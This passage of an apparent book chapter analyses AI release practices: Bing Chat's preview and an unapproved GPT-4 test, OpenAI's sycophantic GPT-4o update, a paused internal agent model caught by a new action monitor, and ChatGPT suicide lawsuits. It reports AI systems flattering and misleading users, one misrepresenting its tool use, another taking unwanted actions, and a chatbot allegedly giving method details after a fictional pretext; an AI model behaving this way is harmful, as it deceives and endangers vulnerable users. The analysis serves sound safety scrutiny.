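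OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023. After training the model, it spent more than six months on safety work and consulted outside experts. By its own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. That is a large improvement, but a relative figure is not enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it leaves out how often either model complied. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers before extending access to more people.

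Some members of the public had been using the model before then, however. Microsoft had built it into Bing, its search engine.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft opened the new Bing, with a chatbot that could search the web, to people on a waiting list. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) reports that in late summer 2022 the company began red teaming the underlying model, having experts deliberately try to make it misbehave, and later did the same with the finished product. Microsoft added filters, required users to sign in, and limited access during the preview so that it could find and fix problems before a wider release.

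Fortune (2023) reported that more than a million people tried the preview in its first two weeks. Microsoft said most of them responded positively, but Bing insulted some users and told others it loved them. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, found a conversation with it so unsettling that he could not sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to users of the preview, that 71% of the ratings on Bing's answers were a thumbs up. It also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company said most people would not encounter the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

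Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 1% is a lot of conversations in a preview of this size. If a million users had one conversation each, about 10,000 would be that long.

The cap was quick, easy to reverse and directed at the cause Microsoft had identified, but it also cut off people who were having long, harmless conversations. Microsoft soon raised it to six turns, and by 25 March to 20 turns per conversation and 200 a day, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) recorded. Microsoft did not publish the rate of hostile replies before and after each change, so outsiders cannot judge whether it raised the cap too soon.

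### The complaint from India and the missing review

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a user had already reported them more than two months before the February launch. On 23 November 2022, Gupta, a user in India, complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude Bing chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that when Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid". Futurism reported that a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm that the company had been testing the chatbot by then.

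Semafor also reported that early testers had encountered problems, and it criticised Microsoft for its lack of transparency. It also quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had together studied the technology's potential harms before release. Both accounts can be true. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the Bing team read Gupta's complaint. If the team missed it, Microsoft was running a public test without listening to the participants. If the team read it, Microsoft had been warned about hostile replies and either failed to fix the problem or thought the fix had worked.

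Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such decisions. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. But a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge or the board's clearance, and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised the findings. The country and year suggest that Gupta was part of this test.

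Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also described the missing review when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents and follow its safety procedures reliably as the technology became more powerful. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, adds that chief executive Sam Altman did not tell the board about the unapproved test.

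In 2024, some OpenAI employees reportedly believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this. The denial does not fully answer the later accounts, since Microsoft could have tested the model properly and still not waited for the board. Those accounts may share sources, but they agree on the main point and one of them is court testimony, so the review probably did not take place in time.

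### What makes a stage informative

A stage must expose only a small group, so that a failure harms few people. The developer must measure an outcome that would reveal the harm it is worried about, and set a rule for stopping in advance, as with any risk acceptance criterion. It must also be able to return to the previous stage, so that it can undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

| Release | Small exposed group | Measured outcome | Rule for stopping | Possible return |
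|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No, but the early versions were weaker | Credibility, detection and visible misuse | Possible reasons named, but no threshold | No |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Size unknown | None published | Board review reportedly skipped | Yes |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No | User feedback, but no published failure rate | None published | Yes |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Waiting list, but over a million users in two weeks | Ratings and conversation length, but no published rate of hostile replies | None published | Yes, and Microsoft restricted it |
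| GPT-4, March 2023 | Paying subscribers first | Compliance with forbidden requests, before release | None published | Yes |

GPT-2 had the best published measurements, but OpenAI had the least ability to act on them. The chatbots' developers could have changed them or shut them down within hours, but had not said publicly what would make them do so. Utah's prescribing pilots, by contrast, reduce oversight in numbered stages.

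Microsoft could easily have written a stopping rule for Bing Chat. For example, it could have had people read a random sample of conversations with 50 or more messages, and stopped admitting users if more than one in 1,000 contained an insult or a declaration of love from the chatbot. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 3,000 such conversations with neither kind of reply to be 95% confident that the rate was below that limit. If only 1% of conversations were that long, ordinary users would have had to hold about 300,000 conversations to produce that sample.

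This arithmetic partly supports Microsoft's argument, since a small group using Bing normally would probably have missed the problem. But Microsoft could have recruited a few dozen testers to hold long conversations. At an hour each, they could have completed 3,000 in a few weeks. Microsoft could also have automated some of the work. By April 2023 it had a system in which one program simulated the user and GPT-4 labelled harmful replies, while people checked its labels against their own. Microsoft could therefore reasonably have tested the effect of conversation length before launch, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what Bing would say to Roose.

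A stage must also last long enough for researchers to study the system's effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval, but that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. It also describes how Stability AI lost control of its timetable in 2022, when its image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked before the planned release, 12 days after the company began offering it through a hosted service.

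### Users as test subjects

If developers learn about harm from real use, their users are test subjects, and many never agreed to be. The objection is strongest in the Indian case, where people using a search engine reportedly did not know they were testing GPT-4. Bing's later users had at least joined a waiting list for a preview, and ChatGPT users could read about its faults. But signing up for a new product is weak evidence that someone understood the risks. As with BlenderBot 3, users also could not consent for anyone else.

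OpenAI replies that keeping a system in the laboratory also has risks. Its developers would miss the ways people actually misuse it, and society would have less time to adjust before a much stronger system arrived. OpenAI adds that people who have used AI can take a more informed part in decisions about it. Scott similarly welcomed that Roose's conversation with Bing was "happening out in the open". The Decoder saw some merit in developing AI together with society, but thought the launch contradicted Microsoft's own principles, which call for a well-prepared society and clear guidelines.

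The reply is good when the danger is unknown, the users know they are in a test, and any harm is likely to be small and repairable. It is a reason for somebody to go first, but not for people to do so without being told. It is also much weaker once a problem is known, because a second group of users gains nothing from rediscovering what Gupta had already reported.

### Iterative deployment in 2026

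OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but now puts more emphasis on limited access and the ability to stop. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its own staff a model designed to work unsupervised for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions and can interrupt it. It then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this testing.

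This was an internal trial of a model that carries out tasks, so it is not directly comparable to a public chatbot release. But it comes closer to an informative stage than any launch in the table. The group was small, OpenAI tested the changes against the failures it had seen, and it withdrew the model before any public release. By contrast, its GPT-4o update of April 2025 had already reached the public when the company reversed it. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that testing before deployment remains essential but must be combined with monitoring and the power to pause or roll back. It did not give a failure rate that would have triggered the pause, or one the model had to achieve before staff could use it again.

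## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a launch decision explained by its developer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

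In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI describes the tests, the changes in training and its reasons for launching, and concedes that the launch was a mistake. Willison (2025), in a comment under the same title, compared it to a good report on a service outage. Few developers have explained a release decision in this much detail.

### The review before launch

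OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each release candidate went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No formal power described |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | The impressions of experienced staff after long use of the model | Advisory |
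| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, but tests for false answers and deception mainly tracked progress |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use | Advisory, but decisive in this case |

An A/B test gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of people still using the old one. OpenAI reserved some further checks, such as red teaming, for its most advanced models and for risky new products.

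The only tests that could block the launch were the safety evaluations, which mostly concerned people who wanted to do harm. A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions, so it could easily pass most of these tests. The questions about suicide and health were more relevant to this risk, but OpenAI did not publish the update's results on them.

### How training came to favour flattery

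OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a message, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals assess qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI sets the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

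As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the approval signal gives them 4 and 9. If approval carries 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If approval carries 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to approval would look harmless when OpenAI tested them separately, but together they would reverse the result.

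The update combined the new signal with fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and other changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

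*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) gives another reason why rewarding approval is risky. A model trained on several rewards tends to improve on whichever is easiest to satisfy, and pleasing someone is easier than being right. Lambert, who writes about training language models, also doubted that the people who press thumbs-up are typical users. In Lambert's view, OpenAI had made its training more complicated without expanding its tests to match.

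### The decision and the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe how the company chose the update. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version that staff called HH, and they were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and its praise was excessive.

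The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in particular. Perhaps the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, however, the managers overruled a specific concern about sycophancy, which is harder to defend than overruling a vague feeling.

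No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the review. The company therefore had to weigh good scores against the unease of a few experts, and it launched the update because the people who had tried it liked it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

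OpenAI could reverse this release quickly, as it could not have done with GPT-2, but the version it restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, had a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman had said "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been an improvement on HH, the withdrawn update, but OpenAI still accepted GG's sycophancy as a residual risk in exchange for those gains.

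### Why more ratings would not have helped

Expanding the small A/B test would have made the launch decision worse, because the test measured users' approval and users approved of the fault.

Suppose users like 80% of flattering replies and 70% of other replies, and an update raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 30%. These figures are invented.

Old version: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 70% = 71% approval

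New version: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 70% = 73% approval

The two-point gain equals the increase in flattery (20 percentage points) multiplied by the extra approval that flattery earns (10 percentage points). As long as users prefer flattery, a more sycophantic update will score better.

With 1,000 ratings of each version, the two-point gain is about one standard error (the typical error due to chance), so a cautious analyst would ignore it. With 100,000 ratings of each, it is about ten standard errors and almost certainly real. The analyst would then have good reason to be very confident that users preferred the new version, but might wrongly conclude that it was better for them. The rule of three does not help because it applies only when each test could reveal a failure, and a thumbs-up for a flattering reply cannot reveal one.

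ChatGPT's ratings could reward the fault that BlenderBot 3's flags had mostly missed. An average also gives little weight to a small group of vulnerable users, who may be especially grateful for replies that harm them. And a test lasting days or weeks can miss harm that builds up over months. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, acknowledged some of these problems, saying the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

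A version that users had liked in testing provoked many complaints within two days, possibly because a single compliment is pleasant but constant praise becomes irritating. Alternatively, the people who complained publicly may not have been typical users. Either way, they described what was wrong with the model, which a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot show.

A/B tests can still provide safety evidence if someone checks the replies for the fault itself. With the invented rates above, trained raters could read 200 replies from each version and find flattery in about 20 of the old ones and 60 of the new. That difference is roughly five standard errors, so raters could detect the problem from 400 carefully judged replies, even though it would not be visible in 200,000 user ratings.

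### A known fault and the limits of testing

One lesson OpenAI drew was that "our evals won't catch everything". This repeats the argument for iterative deployment, applied to subtle problems such as changes in tone, and the argument is right for some faults. For example, testers could hardly have anticipated "calculator hacking", which first appeared in a later model, GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

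Sycophancy was a foreseeable harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions, including one from Anthropic. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the launch. In March, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into them.

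Lambert is more sympathetic. A developer may check hundreds of measures before a release, new models often feel strange, and engineers have good reason to trust numbers over impressions. If one uneasy tester could veto an update, OpenAI might release very little. Existing tests might also have missed the problem. Public sycophancy tests largely check whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user, so a model could pass them and still praise a terrible business plan.

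These are good reasons to forgive a developer for an imperfect test, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Even without treating the testers' unease as a veto, OpenAI could have looked more closely at a few hundred replies, which would have taken days. Waiting would have done users little harm, since they already had a working version of ChatGPT. By the ALARP test, a few days' delay would hardly have been a grossly disproportionate precaution for a product with 500 million weekly users.

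Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. Lambert thought the flattery came from a simple error in training and testing, and reported that those who shape models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about retention. But the New York Times later reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the team that ran it, and that HH did well on that measure. OpenAI could therefore have selected for flattery without intending to.

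### The promised changes

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. The promise addressed its mistaken decision to launch the April update.

OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. Some updates would have an "alpha" phase, in which users could volunteer to try a model and comment on it before launch. The company would also test more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

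At the end of July, Georgetown Law objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done any of this, because it had published no technical details and arranged no independent checks. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, supplied some evidence. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

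OpenAI had therefore begun to test for sycophancy before release and to look for it directly in A/B tests. The result from real use is more persuasive, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can improve more on a score it is trained on than in real use. But the percentages show only the relative change. OpenAI did not report how common sycophancy remained or what score would have stopped the launch.

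The evidence from 2026 is weaker. The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) have no section on sycophancy, and neither does the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 "early-access partners", which resembles the promised alpha phase, although partners may not be much like ordinary volunteers.

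The newer cards do cover emotional reliance, where the model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for this in October 2025. The later version uses long conversations with a simulated user who tries to draw out bad replies. Among the larger models, the share of acceptable replies was 98.5% for GPT-5.4, 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a test for it can miss sycophantic replies, since a chatbot may flatter someone about their business plan without making them dependent.

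OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes a better use of A/B tests than in April 2025, when the company relied on whether users liked the model. In offline tests, the new model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI then checked replies from its online experiments for harm, found no increase in undesirable ones, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

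None of this proves that OpenAI would now block a popular but sycophantic update. In 2026 it paused an internal model that had taken unwanted actions, which suggests that bad behaviour can stop a deployment. But that model had no public following, and the company still faces commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

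GPT-4o also remained available long after OpenAI had measured the improvement in its successor. OpenAI had planned to retire it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then it had featured in several lawsuits and still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

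### Replaying old conversations

A newer method could catch a fault like HH's without relying on users' approval. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing identifying details from recent conversations and deleting the old model's last reply from each. The candidate model writes a new reply, and an automated grader checks it for known faults. A separate audit looks for new faults. Because the conversations are a representative sample, OpenAI can estimate how often each fault would occur after release. The method cannot measure faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, but HH's flattery was probably far more common than that.

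However, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) does not include sycophancy among the 20 categories of bad behaviour it tracks. The categories do include emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, which cover some of the worst replies a sycophantic model can give. The audit might also detect an unusual amount of flattery, but a dedicated grader would be more dependable for a fault OpenAI already knows about.

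The forecasts are often good. Across the GPT-5 models that OpenAI studied, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. The previous model's rate was 12.6, so the forecast implied a slight improvement, but the problem became about two and a half times as common.

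## ChatGPT and users in distress: failure rates, lawsuits and the fairness argument

In October 2025, six months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. A California couple had already sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Dozens of other people and nine US states have since sued. OpenAI disputes many of their allegations and argues that nobody could make such a widely used product perfectly safe.

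### More than a million people a week

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the results and the share of weekly users who showed each of three signs of distress. The numbers of people below apply those shares to the more than 800 million weekly users reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025).

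| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People per week | Good replies on hard tests, August 2025 model | Good replies, October 2025 model | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% | 42% |

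The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. OpenAI warns that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that a small change in its method could noticeably change the totals.

The table does not show how many people ChatGPT failed. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 9% failure rate on suicide does not apply to all 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide had become 65% less common, but it did not publish the rate before or after. If the old model had failed 1% of the 1.2 million, the improvement would have cut the number of people failed each week from 12,000 to 4,200. At 0.1%, the number would have fallen from 1,200 to 420.

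The high October scores also call for caution because OpenAI used the same guides to good and bad replies to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' own comparison shows a real but smaller improvement, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Even a model that always satisfied one clinician would therefore often fail to satisfy another, which is a point in OpenAI's favour.

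The scores for the August model are more troubling. It had been in public use for over two months when OpenAI reported that it handled only 27% of hard conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies as intended. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm. Now, almost three years after launching ChatGPT, it promised to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases.

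OpenAI's newer figures count replies instead of people. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured a rate of emotional reliance of 32.1 per 100,000 real replies, or 321,000 per billion. It has not published a comparable rate for the suicidal conversations in the table.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the death of their son, Adam. Their allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial, draw heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT.

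According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, Adam used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. In December 2024 he mentioned suicidal thoughts. Over the following months he asked about methods, and ChatGPT allegedly gave him detailed information, sometimes after first offering crisis resources. Once it resisted until he said he was building a character. He told it about several suicide attempts. When he considered leaving a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to, and it later offered to help him write a farewell letter.

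The Raines blame decisions that OpenAI made before Adam started confiding in ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that Altman moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a later plaintiff alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into one week. She quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew the result of the testing. The Washington Post had published the remark in July 2024, when OpenAI responded that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that the company had not cut corners.

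A week is long enough to run many thousands of automated conversations, so the length of the testing matters less than its content. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the Raines' more precise allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". The Raines infer this from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, so they will need OpenAI's internal records to prove it. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored a photograph Adam sent in his last conversation at zero for self-harm risk, though the photograph plainly showed his intentions.

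OpenAI had partly acknowledged both problems in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that it had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

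OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Its terms forbid people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This argument is the weakest part of the defence, because a suicidal teenager is exactly the kind of user whose behaviour a developer should plan for under ISO/IEC Guide 51. The details of Adam's conversations may have been unforeseeable, but OpenAI evidently did foresee the general danger, since it tested for self-harm and trained its models to refer people to helplines.

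### The coordinated cases and the state suits

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California suits, including *Raine*. His order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put them on hold until a single trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who petitioned argued that the cases involved the same product and would meet the same defences, and that separate courts might rule inconsistently.

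In July there were about two dozen suits in the group, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

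In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after the improvements in OpenAI's table. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his father's allegations that ChatGPT romanticised death in discussions of ancient philosophy and did not end the conversation when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If the allegations are true, the newer safeguards missed a danger that built up through an apparently intellectual conversation, though a single case cannot show how often that happens.

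States have taken a different legal route, starting with Florida, which sued on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. It contrasts OpenAI's assurances to parents and advertisements for health advice with cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or helped people plan shootings.

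Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight complaints should not count as eight independent findings.

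A state can usually win a consumer-protection case by proving that a company misled people about its product. It does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The states suing OpenAI say that the harms were foreseeable and that the company misled the public into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If the states proved this deception, they would establish that OpenAI had promised more safety than it delivered, but not how much it should have delivered. A company could also avoid such suits by promising less.

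In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Fortune notes that all of the states' examples may date from before that launch. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, had just reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

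### Two tests for a defective design

In US law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This strict liability normally applies to products and not to services, so there is a dispute over which ChatGPT is. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). However, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another chatbot in which a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the app's design to proceed. She distinguished the design from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The EU's new product liability rules avoid this dispute by expressly including software.

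If ChatGPT is a product, a jury could use either of two tests to decide whether its design was defective. California courts have recognised both since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the first test, consumer expectations, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test. They could argue that no parent expects a homework helper to give a suicidal child information about methods, and that a juror can see this without knowing anything about language models.

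OpenAI could cite a later decision, *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which California's highest court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. How a language model should behave after months of conversation may be too technical for that. Anyone who has read the warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes should expect some, though hardly of this kind. But assuring parents that it is safe for teenagers raises expectations, so a company's marketing can affect whether its design counts as defective.

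Jurors applying the consumer expectations test do not weigh benefits. If ChatGPT fell below the minimum safety that people reasonably expect, the help it gave to other users is no defence. In this respect the test resembles an absolute limit on risk, although it sets no numerical limit.

The second test weighs risk against utility. Under the version published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff must identify that alternative. California is more favourable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what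 it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for consumers, such as over-refusal in a chatbot.

This is close to ALARP, but without the gross disproportion test. In *Raine*, the result depends on which alternative design the jury considers. The Los Angeles Times reported that the family wants OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts and automatically end any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

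Ending conversations automatically has the largest drawbacks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and the second is optimistically low.

Correctly flagged: 1,200,000 × 0.9 = 1,080,000

Missed: 1,200,000 × 0.1 = 120,000

Wrongly flagged: 798,800,000 × 0.001 ≈ 800,000

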